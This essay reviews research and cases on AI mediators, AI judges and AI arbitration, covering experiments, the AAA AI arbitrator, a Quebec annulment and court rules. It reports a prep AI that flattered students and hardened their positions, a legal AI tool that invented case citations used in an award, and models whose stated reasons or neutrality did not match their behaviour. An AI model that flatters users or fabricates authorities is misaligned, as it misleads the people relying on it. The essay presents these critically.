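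Before language models, software for post-settlement settlement, which proposes improvements to a deal the parties have already reached, did poorly. Yang and Nyarko describe a 1997 study in which 14 pairs with an inefficient first deal reached this stage and only three improved their deal. In a 2016 study, 21 of 163 such pairs did. These systems calculated proposals from preferences people had entered before bargaining, and people in the 1997 study said theirs had since changed. Improving a deal also meant reopening talks with the other side, which people found unpleasant.

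Yang and Nyarko replaced the forms with a conversation. They had 344 people bargain in pairs over a web domain that a geography teacher had bought by mistake and a small business owner wanted. In half of the experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then interviewed each person privately for three minutes, and a second copy of the model used both interviews to draft a new agreement. The interviewer could see the first deal and the messages that led to it, but not either person's confidential instructions.

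Of the 75 pairs that reached a first deal and completed this version, 65 (87%) adopted the AI's proposal. In nine pairs only one person accepted, and in one pair neither did. People in the AI group rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.90 for people who got no interview. They also thought the agreement was fairer.

The proposals kept the same price in 73 of the 75 pairs. They added other terms, most often about when to close and pay, and who would handle the transfer and its fees. Every proposal included such terms, compared with 16% of the same pairs' first deals.

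Yang and Nyarko take the high acceptance rate as evidence that the AI routinely found Pareto improvements. Acceptance is good evidence that both people expected to be no worse off, because either could have kept the first deal, and people usually cling to deals they have already made. But people can misjudge a clause, especially after a few minutes with a contract about a domain that doesn't exist. The instructions also described the AI as looking for "win-win improvements" and promised a bonus based on the whole agreement, including terms other than price, so someone who couldn't tell what a new clause was worth had some reason to accept it anyway.

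The satisfaction ratings have a similar weakness because the comparison group had no interview, so some of the 0.74 points may come from the attention rather than the new terms. Nobody scored the agreements independently. A stronger test would assign each term a known value for each person, then count how many accepted proposals left someone worse off. Even so, 87% is far above what the older software achieved, and the unchanged prices suggest that the AI added to the deals without shifting money between the sides.

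### Calming an angry dispute

Hale and Gratch tested AI mediation on people who were supposed to be angry, unlike the domain's buyer and seller, who had just agreed on a price and had no grievances. In their experiment, 164 people played an online seller whose customer, always played by an AI, claimed to have received the wrong basketball jersey. The seller had refused a refund, and each side had posted a bad review of the other. Each dispute had an AI mediator, a human mediator or none. The human mediators were crowd workers who had read short instructions.

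The AI mediator did reduce hostility. Another AI model estimated how much of each message expressed anger, fear or sadness. In the seller's messages, this share fell from 24% just before the AI mediator spoke to 18% just after. It didn't fall significantly after human mediators spoke, or at the moments in unmediated disputes when the AI would have stepped in. The measure is rough, because the model's ratings agreed only moderately with people's on anger and not at all on fear.

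The AI also proposed trades more often, at 38% of its opportunities compared with 7% for the human mediators. In one case it offered two options: a brief apology in exchange for store credit and a new review, or a full refund if the customer returned the jersey. A human mediator told the parties that they would both have to compromise. Hale and Gratch see the AI's approach as closer to evaluative than to facilitative mediation.

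All this had little measurable effect on the outcome. The AI's advantage over human mediators in total gains was larger in disputes with more scope for trades, but this result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). Talks ended in impasse in 47% of disputes with the AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human, but these differences could easily be due to chance. With 50 to 59 disputes in each group, the experiment was likely to detect only differences of about 27 percentage points or more.

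The set-up also removed the hardest part of a mediator's job, which is finding out how much each side cares about each issue. Both kinds of mediator could see this information, so they didn't have to ask for it and nobody could lie to them about it. Professional mediators would also be a tougher comparison.

An earlier paper from the same research group has a similar limit. In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, Hale, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed 106 people two ways of intervening in a past dispute, one from an AI and one from a novice human. Of these people, 71 preferred the AI's intervention and 35 preferred the human's. In 98 live disputes with novice human mediators, the mediators who acted more as the AI would have got better results. But they may simply have been better mediators, and the AI did not take part in the live disputes.

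### Preparing the parties one at a time

Mediators often meet each party alone before bringing them together. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, cite a survey in which 34% of mediators in civil cases and 61% in family cases skipped substantive talks of this kind. They built an AI system to do the job and compared it with human mediators they describe as professionals. None of the other experiments discussed here made such a comparison.

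Thirty-eight students preparing for an argument with two roommates about chores, quiet hours and guests each talked to the AI or a human mediator for about ten minutes. A separate part of the AI system estimated the student's preferences and attitudes, and its typical error was 36% smaller than the human mediators'. Students' trust in the mediator rose by similar amounts whether the mediator was the AI or a human.

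However, the AI was too agreeable. It affirmed what the student said in 36.6% of its messages, about twice the human rate. After talking to the AI, students rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before (+0.20 on a five-point scale), while those who talked to a human rated them as less important (−0.36). If the AI had prepared all three roommates this way, it would have treated them equally but left each of them less willing to compromise.

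Bergen and Kraus then told the AI to affirm less, challenge vague answers and ask how the roommates might see things. Another 22 students tried the new version.

| | First AI version | Human mediators | Revised AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages that affirmed the student | 36.6% | 18.9% | 16.8% |
| Trust in the mediator, before and after (1–5) | 2.80 → 3.47 | 3.09 → 3.73 | 3.00 → 3.41 |
| Confidence as a negotiator, before and after (1–5) | 3.53 → 3.87 | 2.91 → 3.82 | 3.68 → 4.41 |

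The flattery was therefore fairly easy to remove, though the rise in trust was no longer statistically significant. The students' roommates were fictional, so nobody knows whether either version would have led to a better agreement.

### The Habermas Machine

The best-known AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, worked with political opinions rather than deals. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it in October 2024 and named it after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes how it works. People write down their views on an issue, and a language model drafts statements that might express the group's common ground. Another model, trained on people's rankings of earlier statements, predicts how each member would rank the drafts. The members then rank the four most promising drafts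 and criticise the winner, and the system revises it.

The study involved 5,734 UK residents, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). More than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, who were ordinary participants, not professionals. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) notes that groups were less divided after the process than before. The same team then found similar shifts on some topics in a demographically representative sample.

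The first round of statements weighted majority and minority views by how many people held them, and the versions revised after criticism gave minority views more weight than that. Yet *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* points out that people's own positions moved more towards the majority view, so a statement that treats both sides fairly can still move one side more than the other.

Critics have objected to the system's aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by the scholar Volpe that Habermas himself never wanted deliberation steered towards consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that choosing what to optimise means choosing what deliberation is for. This objection also applies to settlements, because a mediator that aims only for agreement will push a van buyer to accept $200 even when the buyer would do better in court.

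Otherwise, the Habermas Machine reveals little about bargaining. Its statements bound nobody, and participants had no lowest price to hide.

### Swapping the parties

A mediator can be effective without being even-handed. If an AI in the mileage dispute always proposed a refund $300 too low, many buyers would still accept it to avoid going to court, and they might report being satisfied. Researchers could test even-handedness directly by running the same dispute twice, changing only an irrelevant detail such as a party's name, dialect or speaking order, and comparing the proposed refunds.

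Researchers have mostly used such swaps to test how models assign blame. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) rewrote accounts of personal conflicts in four versions, covering each combination of the writer's gender and the other person's. In one account, someone finds a partner's dried-up contact lenses around the home and drops them on him in protest. The models' judgments favoured women, and leniency alone didn't explain the pattern. *Harsher on Male?* (2026) likewise describes models that explained the same misconduct differently depending on whether a man or a woman did it.

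A mediator with this tendency could propose a smaller refund when the van's buyer is a man. The tendency might not carry over, because proposing a sum is a different task from assigning blame, but mediation usually requires some judgment about who did what.

Bias may also get worse when a model considers both parties together, as a mediator must. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports this for dialect. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) found something similar for opinions. It gave four models pairs of opposing stances on issues without a clear consensus, switched the order of the stances, and counted how often each model refused to prefer one. When the models acted as judges or debaters, they leaned strongly towards the stance they preferred. So even if a model gives a balanced answer when asked its opinion on tenants and landlords, a developer can't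 conclude from that alone that it will be a neutral mediator.

In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), AI agents acted out Chinese civil disputes, and legal experts compared 20 of these simulations with human versions of the same disputes. The experts preferred the AI for declaring neutrality at the start in five disputes and the human in none. They preferred the human for awareness of fairness during the discussion in five disputes and the AI in two. They judged the rest as ties. The sample is tiny, but the results fit a plausible worry that models are better at declaring neutrality than at staying neutral.

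Cultural bias is harder to test by swapping. *CC-Mediation* (2026) uses synthetic conversations about cross-cultural conflicts to score a mediator on whether the people involved become more accepting of cultural differences. A mediator could score well while consistently proposing terms that suit one culture. *CC-Mediation* also cautions that real conflicts may have more emotional depth and hostility.

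*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) asked models and people to divide resources. The models mostly chose efficient divisions, in which nobody could gain without someone else losing, even when one person got much more than another. People were less inclined to do so. In the van's sale, a preference for efficiency would help an AI mediator find early handover, but not decide how to divide the $500 it creates, since every division of that money is efficient.

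The experiments with live mediation offer only hints about whether AI mediators are even-handed. Yang and Nyarko's AI lowered the price in two pairs and raised it in none, but two pairs are too few to show that it favours buyers. In Hale and Gratch's experiment, the AI mediator's advantage in disputes with more scope for trades was significant for sellers' points but not for buyers'. The two estimates were close, so the difference in significance isn't evidence of favouritism either.

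Even a small bias towards buyers or sellers would matter, because one model may handle thousands of disputes and would push every settlement in the same direction. Human mediators have biases too, but these differ from person to person and partly cancel out across a city's disputes. A model is easier to test for bias, however, because unlike a human mediator it can handle the same case again with the names switched and no memory of the first attempt.

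### Could a biased mediator be more believable?

In *Which Side Are You On?*, Kydd (2003) argues that a mediator with a known bias can be more believable than a neutral one.

Suppose a mediator tells the van's seller that the buyer will sue unless the seller pays $1,000. If the mediator's only goal is a settlement, it has a reason to give this warning even if it is false, because a frightened seller will pay more, which makes a settlement more likely. The seller therefore has little reason to believe it. A mediator that also aims to save the seller money would tell the seller if the buyer were bluffing, so the seller can take its advice to pay seriously.

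In Kydd's model, the mediator's bias has to fall within a range. The mediator must care enough about the seller's money to risk a failed settlement when the buyer seems weak. But if it cares far more than the seller does, it will hide a real threat to prevent any payment. The mediator also needs its own information about the buyer, a condition that Fey and Ramsay later showed to be necessary.

Kydd illustrates the argument with two wars. In 1982 US Secretary of State Alexander Haig sent an envoy to warn Argentina's ruler that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but Haig sympathised with Britain and the Argentines didn't believe it. In 1999 Russia, which was known to favour Serbia, warned the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic about a possible NATO ground invasion, and he accepted NATO's terms. The cases fit the theory, but they also differ in other ways; for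 example, NATO had already been bombing Serbia for weeks.

Larger studies offer more support for neutral mediators. *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management* combines a model with data on conflicts and concludes that impartial mediators generally do better than biased ones. *Bias and balance in civil war mediation* (Menninga, 2023) found that balanced mediation made agreement more likely in civil wars between 1989 and 2005. Kydd's model also covers only one of a mediator's tasks, warning a party about the other side's resolve. It doesn't apply to a suggestion about early handover, which the parties can judge for themselves.

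An unbiased mediator can also give a credible warning. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues extend Kydd's model and argue that democracies make more believable mediators because their media are more likely to expose a lie. An AI mediator could face similar scrutiny if outsiders checked how often the buyers it described as ready to sue did so. They could check only the cases in which the seller ignored the warning, because a buyer who has received the money has no reason to sue. The seller doubts the warning because the mediator wants a settlement, so a developer also shouldn't reward the model for settling cases, just as the mediators' standards warn against fees that depend on the result.

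## Can an AI decide a dispute, and who has allowed it?

If mediation fails, the van's buyer can take the dispute over the mileage to someone with the power to decide it. A language model can read both sides' papers and write a judgment in minutes. Two experiments have compared models' judgments with those of American federal judges in cases the judges had already decided.

### A war-crimes appeal

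In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) reused an experiment that the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had run with 31 judges and later with 91 law students. The case came from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a military chief of aiding war crimes because he supported an army that committed them. On appeal, he argued that prosecutors also had to prove he had directed his help specifically at the crimes.

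Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant. Some participants received an earlier ruling that such proof was unnecessary, which supported the conviction, while others received one that required it, which supported overturning the conviction. The defendant was either a remorseful man who later worked for reconciliation or an unrepentant one who ridiculed the tribunal. His later conduct was meant to be irrelevant to the legal question.

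OpenAI's GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. The differences that Posner and Saran report imply these rates of upholding the conviction:

| Defendant | Precedent favours | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Upholding | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Sympathetic | Overturning | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Unsympathetic | Upholding | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Unsympathetic | Overturning | 72% | 88% | 61% |

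GPT-4o and the students responded to the precedent but not significantly to the defendant's character. The judges did the opposite, upholding 93% of the unsympathetic defendant's convictions and 56% of the sympathetic one's.

Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o applied precedent competently. That seems generous, because the model upheld the conviction in 76% of the runs where the precedent favoured overturning it. The precedents weren't binding, so a judge could lawfully disagree with them, but the students followed the one favouring reversal more often than GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran suspect that the model had learned from its training text that most appeals fail. In a real appeal court, a habit of upholding decisions would help whoever won the first trial.

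The judges' results are also shaky, because only about eight judges decided each version. They upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction more often when precedent favoured him than when it didn't. Neither theory of judging predicts that pattern, but a few votes could account for it.

Posner and Saran repeated the test with other models and settings. In 12 of the 14 repeats, the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'. But in four of the eight repeats where models read all the papers in full, the defendant's character did affect the result, once in the opposite direction from its effect on the judges. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed the details about his character because it worked from summaries, but they report that it read summaries only of the trial judgment and the precedent. Those details were in the agreed facts and the parties' briefs, which it received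 in full. So it is unclear why his character affected the results of only some models.

### A car accident and a cap on damages

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) turned to a more ordinary case, which Daniel Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 judges. A driver and his friend live in the same state and crash in another. The friend is severely injured, and a court values her pain, scarring and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law, as the case describes it, caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law has no cap. The judge must decide which state's law applies.

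The experimenters varied three things:

- **The court.** A Wyoming court must follow a fixed rule and apply the law of the place where the accident happened. A South Dakota court must follow a looser standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to be the state where both people lived.
- **The states.** The accident happened in Kansas and both people lived in Nebraska, or the reverse.
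- **The people.** Either the injured passenger or the driver was the more sympathetic of the two.

GPT-5 decided each of the eight versions 25 times and gave the answer the experimenters counted as correct in all 200 runs. No students took part in this experiment. The judges gave the correct answer, by the same count, 52% of the time, or 61% if each version counts equally. With that equal weighting, they scored 77% under Wyoming's rule and 45% under South Dakota's standard. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges significantly favoured the more sympathetic party, so the contrast from the war-crimes case did not reappear.

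The judges seem to have disliked the cap. Only 31% chose Kansas law, although it was the expected answer for 46% of them. They had 50 minutes and no clerks or colleagues to consult, so their scores may understate how well judges do in real cases.

Other models' scores varied widely. Google's Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's perfect score. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92%, GPT-4o 90%, o4-mini 79%, Llama 4 Maverick 75%, and Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 both scored 50%. GPT-4.1 always chose the law of the parties' home state, which was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming one.

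GPT-5's perfect score also depends on a disputable answer key. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard always points to the parties' home state, because it requires judges to weigh several connections, including where the injury happened. One judge chose Kansas law because the crash, the car rental and the medical treatment were all there. If that was a legitimate use of the standard, then in half of its runs GPT-5 only read the law as the experimenters did. Wyoming's rule is much less open to argument, and there GPT-5 led the judges by 23 percentage points instead of 55.

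### Does following the rules make a good judge?

Legal scholars use the term "formalists" for judges who stick to the legal materials. Realists point out that judges often look beyond those materials, and many think judges should do so when a rule would produce an unjust or absurd result.

A formalist would say that the models were more impartial than the judges, because two people who gave the same help to the same army should get the same answer on appeal, even if one of them later showed remorse. Posner and Saran cite a 2018 study of bail in New York, where the law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would flee, but many considered other things too. A statistical model that predicted flight risk could have reduced jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime.

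Realists reply that few disputes depend on one measurable thing, and that judges' departures from the rules help improve the law. The accident case offers some support. Klerman and Spamann ran their experiment in 2017 and 2018, and in 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap as unconstitutional, so judges who avoided the cap had anticipated the change. But the Kansas court changed the law openly and gave reasons that others could criticise. A judge who dislikes the cap and quietly picks Nebraska law helps one plaintiff but leaves the cap in place for later plaintiffs.

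Discretion also seems easier to justify in the accident case than in the war-crimes appeal. The cap would have left a badly injured woman with a third of what a court said she had lost. The military chief's later work for reconciliation did little to show whether he had aided the crimes.

Posner and Saran lean towards the human judges, mainly because GPT-4o decided the war-crimes appeal the way law students did, and hardly anyone thinks students make better judges than professionals. But students could be worse judges overall and still be right to ignore a defendant's remorse, which weakens this argument.

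Suppose the van's contract gives the buyer seven days to complain about the mileage, and the buyer spends those days in hospital. Judging by its record, GPT-5 would probably reject a complaint made on the tenth day unless the legal materials contained an exception. A human judge might look harder for one. That would be kinder to this buyer but would make the deadline less certain for every seller. Buyers with less moving stories also might not get the same help.

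### The same case in different words

An AI judge also needs to give the same answer each time it is asked the same question. When Posner and Saran repeated their 100 GPT-4o runs with the same settings, 24 outcomes changed. The overall pattern stayed the same, but a defendant's conviction could still depend on which run decided the case.

Small changes to the instructions had odd effects, even though the law and the facts stayed the same. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that real judges often consider sympathy, it still ignored the defendant's character, but precedent no longer affected its decisions. When they asked it to adopt particular legal philosophies, including realism, it upheld the conviction every time and adjusted its explanation to suit. When they asked it to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar instead of as a judge, it followed precedent more closely but agreed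 more often with the conviction of the sympathetic defendant.

In a 2025 study that Posner and Saran cite, Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme asked models which of two parties should win a series of invented legal disputes. The models often gave different answers to the same question, even on the setting meant to minimise randomness, and some did so on as many as half the questions. Another 2025 study, by Brandon Waldon and colleagues, found that slight changes in wording often produced very different answers to legal questions. The order of the material can matter too. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues showed that models grading pairs of answers often favoured whichever came first.

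Newer models may be steadier. GPT-5 still scored 100% in the accident case when Posner and Saran told it that it was in an experiment and asked it directly to consider sympathy. But that case has a fairly clear answer, at least under Wyoming's rule. Wording is more likely to change the decision when the evidence is closely balanced, such as on whether the van's seller knew about the mileage.

A tribunal could run each case several times, with the buyer's argument first in half the runs and the seller's first in the other half, and send the case to a human if the result changed. This would catch unstable answers, but not a consistent mistake such as GPT-4.1's in Wyoming.

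### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

The association launched its AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes between two parties who rely on documents alone. Its staff developed the system using past construction awards and examples labelled by experts.

The parties submit their papers, and the AI summarises each side's case. The parties check the summaries and can correct them. The AI then analyses the issues and drafts an award, and a human arbitrator reviews the reasoning, makes any changes and signs the award, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA® Wins Legalweek Leaders in Tech Law Award for the AI Arbitrator*. The human is therefore the adjudicator, at least formally, but starts from the AI's draft.

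Both parties have to consent to using the system, either in their contract or after the dispute begins. This requirement has probably slowed its use. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), an article from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that the system had not issued its first award as of March 2026, partly for this reason. At that time, the association expected to extend it to other kinds of cases later in the year.

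The association claims savings of 35–45% in cost and 20–25% in time compared with ordinary documents-only arbitration. *International Arbitration*, by the law firm Akin Gump, says similar figures came from trials and adds that the association projects a typical small case will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. No awards had been issued by March, so these early figures could not have come from completed cases. They also cover only speed and cost, not whether the draft awards are right.

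Training on past awards should help the system decide as experienced arbitrators would, but it could also preserve their mistakes. If arbitrators tended to trust a contractor's paperwork over a homeowner's, an AI trained on their awards might do the same.

The association also offers a Resolution Simulator, which Quinn Emanuel describe as using the same analytical reasoning to predict an outcome from one party's papers. A party could sensibly use it to find out that its claim is weak and settle. It might also rewrite its argument until the simulator predicted a win, then submit that version to the real system. Lawyers already tailor arguments to particular judges, but they can't test those arguments on the judge beforehand.

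### An award that cited invented cases

In *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, an arbitrator used AI without telling the parties. A company that ran a care home claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from a public health authority, mostly for places it had kept available but the authority had not filled. Their agreement gave the company 90 days to file a written notice of disagreement. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021, and the company filed its notice in August 2024. The arbitrator held a half-day hearing and dismissed the claim as too late.

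The company and its trade association asked the Quebec Superior Court to annul the award. In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), the court found that the arbitrator had relied on a scholarly article, three court decisions and an arbitration award that did not exist. These were the only authorities supporting the arbitrator's own reasoning. A real decision with a reference number similar to that of the invented award was about a deadline set by statute, not by contract.

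Judge Martin Sheehan annulled the award because the arbitrator had departed from the procedure the parties had agreed to, which was for a person they had chosen to decide the case. He did not base the annulment on an error in the result. Quebec courts can't review an arbitrator's legal reasoning on its merits, and Sheehan noted that the province's Court of Appeal had already enforced a similar notice requirement in a construction contract.

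The Quebec Superior Court gave several reasons why an arbitrator may not delegate a decision. Parties choose arbitrators for their expertise and judgment, and the public has to trust the process. Arbitrators must also keep their deliberations secret, and sharing a case with an AI tool could breach that duty. Finally, writing out the reasons for a decision is part of making it, because people who try to justify their first impression often discover it was wrong.

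An arbitrator may still use research assistants, clerks, translators and notes from the parties' lawyers, and may consult colleagues. The court did not object to reliable AI tools in themselves. But the arbitrator must remain responsible for the reasons, and nobody else may control them.

Judge Sheehan inferred from the invented authorities that the arbitrator had delegated his power and abandoned his duty to check the result. But according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*, the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, told *Global Arbitration Review* that he had written the award himself and only then asked a legal AI tool to add supporting authorities, which he did not check. The invented cases prove that he was careless, but they are weaker evidence that a machine decided the case. Still, the parties could not know which had happened, and a party could reasonably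 think that reading real cases would have changed his mind.

The Quebec Superior Court added that not every award with false references must be annulled. A court has to weigh how serious the breach was, whether it damaged the integrity of the process and whether it affected the award. Minor use of AI, or a false citation on a side issue, might not justify annulment. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* likewise does not read the case as a general ban on AI, and argues that it could guide courts elsewhere because Quebec's rule closely follows international arbitration law.

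Other countries might decide such a case differently. Mayer Brown explains that French law allows only a natural person to serve as an arbitrator, so a French court could annul an award if an AI had really made the decision. In England, a party challenging an award for this kind of irregularity must show substantial injustice, and might lose if the result would have been the same without it. Under that test, the care home would have had to show that real authorities might have led the arbitrator to excuse a notice filed nearly three years after the refusal.

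The ruling raises a harder question about the American Arbitration Association's system, which is designed to have AI draft the award. The Quebec court thought that the arbitrator should write the decision personally. But it also based its ruling on the procedure the parties had chosen, and parties who opt for the AI arbitrator have agreed to let software write the first draft. Their consent probably makes that delegation acceptable, provided that the human arbitrator does more than sign the draft.

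The distinction between assistance and delegation will get harder to enforce as models improve. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect too much reliance on AI when an award contains no invented cases. An arbitrator who lets a good model decide everything could produce an award that looks exactly like careful human work. Requiring arbitrators to disclose their use of AI and keep records of it would help with honest arbitrators and give a court something to examine when a party suspects an arbitrator of being dishonest.

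### Rules for courts

Official rules mostly allow AI to help judges but not to replace them. The Canadian Judicial Council, which the Quebec Superior Court quotes, forbids judges from delegating their decisions to any computer program, however capable. Guidance for judges in England and Wales, updated in October 2025, made them personally responsible for anything produced in their name and advised against relying on AI for legal research or analysis.

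The European Union's AI Act does not ban AI from courts, but it classes a system as high-risk if a judicial authority uses it to help research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a particular case. The same applies to similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration, when the outcome has legal effects for the parties. Purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments, are not classed as high-risk. The Act's preamble states that AI may support judges but humans must make the final decision.

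Companies that supply high-risk systems must manage the risks these systems pose, use suitable data, keep logs and design the systems so that people can oversee them. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

A preamble guides the interpretation of a law but doesn't create duties by itself, so the Act leaves it somewhat unclear whether a machine may decide an arbitration when both parties want it to. National law may settle the question first, as it does in France. A rule that a human must make the final decision also achieves little if that person has only ten minutes for each case.

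### Who answers for a wrong decision?

Critics worry that nobody will answer for an AI's mistakes, because an AI can't lose a reputation, a promotion or a job as a human judge can. The American Arbitration Association replies that the human arbitrator remains responsible for the decision and the award.

*ARIHQ* suggests that this reply is partly right, because the Quebec Superior Court set the award aside and gave the two sides 60 days to choose someone else to decide the case. But anyone with a legal database could discover that the cases were invented. If the AI tool had supplied real cases and misread them, the award would probably have survived. The court explained that even a "surprising, or even legally tenuous" award cannot be reviewed on its merits. Parties to an arbitration give up most of the appeals they would have in court, so they depend heavily on the arbitrator to check the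 draft.

That arbitrator can check a draft properly only by reading the evidence, and the more they read, the less time the AI saves. An arbitration association could test whether arbitrators check by planting known errors in a few drafts in practice cases and counting how many they catch. Publishing the results would give parties a better reason to trust an arbitrator's signature.

### Do an AI's reasons explain its decision?

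A model can write a clear judgment that doesn't reflect how it reached the result. When Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o for a decision without reasons, it reached much the same results, so writing the explanation seems to have had little effect on them. This removes one benefit the Quebec court saw in written reasons, that writing them exposes bad decisions. Newer models work through a problem before answering, which may restore some of that benefit, but their final reasons may still leave out what mattered to the decision.

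Human judges have a similar problem. The defendant's character influenced the judges in the war-crimes appeal, but none of them mentioned it. Three of the 31 wrote reasons that contradicted their own decision, perhaps because they were short of time, but GPT-4o never did.

Models have an advantage here because outsiders can test them. Posner and Saran found what influenced GPT-4o by changing one fact at a time rather than relying on its explanations. The van's buyer could ask a tribunal to allow the same kind of swap test that can reveal bias in an AI mediator. The Quebec court objected that AI companies keep their code secret, but this test doesn't require the code. The tribunal only has to keep the same version of the model and let the losing party use it.

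Reasons also show the losing party that someone considered their best argument, and help them decide whether to appeal. An AI's reasons can do both if they are accurate and address what the parties said.

### The right to be heard by a person

The Quebec Superior Court relied on the maxim "he who decides must hear". A party hasn't really had a hearing if one person listens and another decides. This fits Fuller's view that adjudication depends on the parties' power to influence the result with proofs and arguments.

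The maxim is hard to satisfy when an AI reads the papers and a human signs the decision. Quinn Emanuel writes that the arbitrator reviews the AI's summaries and the parties' comments on them. If the arbitrator reads little else, the human is deciding a case that the AI heard. A human who reads everything or an AI that decides alone would come closer to satisfying the maxim.

On the other hand, the summaries let parties see how the decision-maker has understood their case and correct any misunderstanding before the decision, a chance they rarely get with a human judge. For instance, the van's buyer might notice that the summary omits the inspection report. With a human arbitrator, the buyer might learn of the mistake only from the award.

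Some people will still want a person to listen, even if an AI would reach the same result. They may want the other party to face someone who can recognise an injustice, or they may doubt that something that has never relied on a promise can judge a broken one. Parties who choose documents-only arbitration have already given up the chance to speak, so they lose less when an AI decides. The objection is much stronger when a case depends on whether a witness is telling the truth, or when a court could send someone to prison or take away their child.

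### Consent, cost and appeal

Genuine consent answers many of these objections. Two construction companies with lawyers can compare an AI arbitrator with a human one and choose the cheaper. The van's buyer, however, might only have clicked "agree" on a marketplace's terms, which sent every dispute to an AI that the marketplace selected and paid for. The marketplace would want to keep its regular sellers happy, and the buyer would have had no practical chance to object. Asking both sides again once a dispute begins would make their consent more meaningful, though a seller who expects to lose might refuse just to cause delay.

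Lower cost is the best argument for letting an AI decide some cases. If a human arbitrator charges $1,500, few people will use one to recover $2,000. A 40% saving would cut the fee to $900, which is still a lot for a $2,000 claim. Human review makes AI arbitration easier to accept, but it also accounts for much of the remaining expense.

A cheaper option would be to let the AI decide first and allow either party to appeal to a human. If an AI decision costs $20, a human one costs $1,000, and one case in five goes to appeal, the average cost is $220 per case. Posner and Saran imagine something similar for low-stakes disputes that a tribunal can settle by applying rules mechanically. In 2023 Geoffrey Vos, then head of civil justice in England and Wales, proposed that parties should always know when a machine has made a decision and be able to appeal to a human judge.

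Arbitration wouldn't ordinarily provide such an appeal, so the parties' agreement or a statute would have to create it. The fee would need to be low enough that a buyer who has just lost $2,000 could afford it. The human judge should read the parties' own papers and form a view before reading the AI's decision, because a judge who starts with the AI's reasoning may repeat its mistake.

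## How much may each role weigh everyone's welfare?

An agent that cared equally about everyone would not automatically favor the van's seller with a high price or the buyer with a low one. Early handover costs the seller $300 and is worth $800 to the buyer, so including it changes the range of acceptable prices from $12,000 to $15,000 into $12,300 to $15,800. The buyer's and seller's gains total $3,500 at any price in the new range, so an agent that wanted only the largest total gain would need another principle to choose a price.

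### Choosing a price

The mathematician John Nash proposed such a principle in 1950. He set four conditions for a reasonable settlement between two bargainers. No other possible settlement should make both better off, and bargainers in identical positions should gain equally. The settlement should stay the same if an option they wouldn't have chosen is removed, or if either person's satisfaction is measured in different units. Nash proved that the only rule that meets all four conditions is to pick the outcome with the highest product of the two bargainers' gains over walking away.

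At a price of P, the seller gains P − 12,300 and the buyer gains 15,800 − P. If each cares only about the money, the product of these gains is highest halfway between the limits, at $14,050, where each gains $1,750.

A utilitarian adds up wellbeing instead. Suppose the buyer is short of money, and a dollar does the buyer twice as much good as it does the seller. Total welfare at price P is then (P − 12,300) + 2(15,800 − P), or 19,300 − P. This rises as the price falls, so among the prices both would accept, it is highest at $12,300. A utilitarian advocate for the seller would therefore settle at that price and leave its own client with no gain.

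| Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Product of gains | Welfare, with the buyer's dollars counting double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12,300 | $0 | $3,500 | 0 | 7,000 |
| $13,000 | $700 | $2,800 | 1,960,000 | 6,300 |
| $14,050 | $1,750 | $1,750 | 3,062,500 | 5,250 |
| $15,000 | $2,700 | $800 | 2,160,000 | 4,300 |
| $15,800 | $3,500 | $0 | 0 | 3,500 |

Only the seller's right to refuse keeps the price from falling below $12,300. By the same formula, welfare would keep rising if the price fell to $10,000, or even to zero. In reality, the buyer would become less needy and the seller more so as the price fell, and further cuts would stop doing good once a dollar mattered equally to both.

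The Nash price stays at $14,050 because counting the buyer's dollars double also doubles the product at every price, so the product is still highest at the middle price. This follows from Nash's condition about units. In his theory, a scale of satisfaction only records one person's preferences, including those between gambles, and its unit is as arbitrary as the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The claim that a dollar does the buyer more good than the seller compares two people, and Nash's rule does not use such comparisons.

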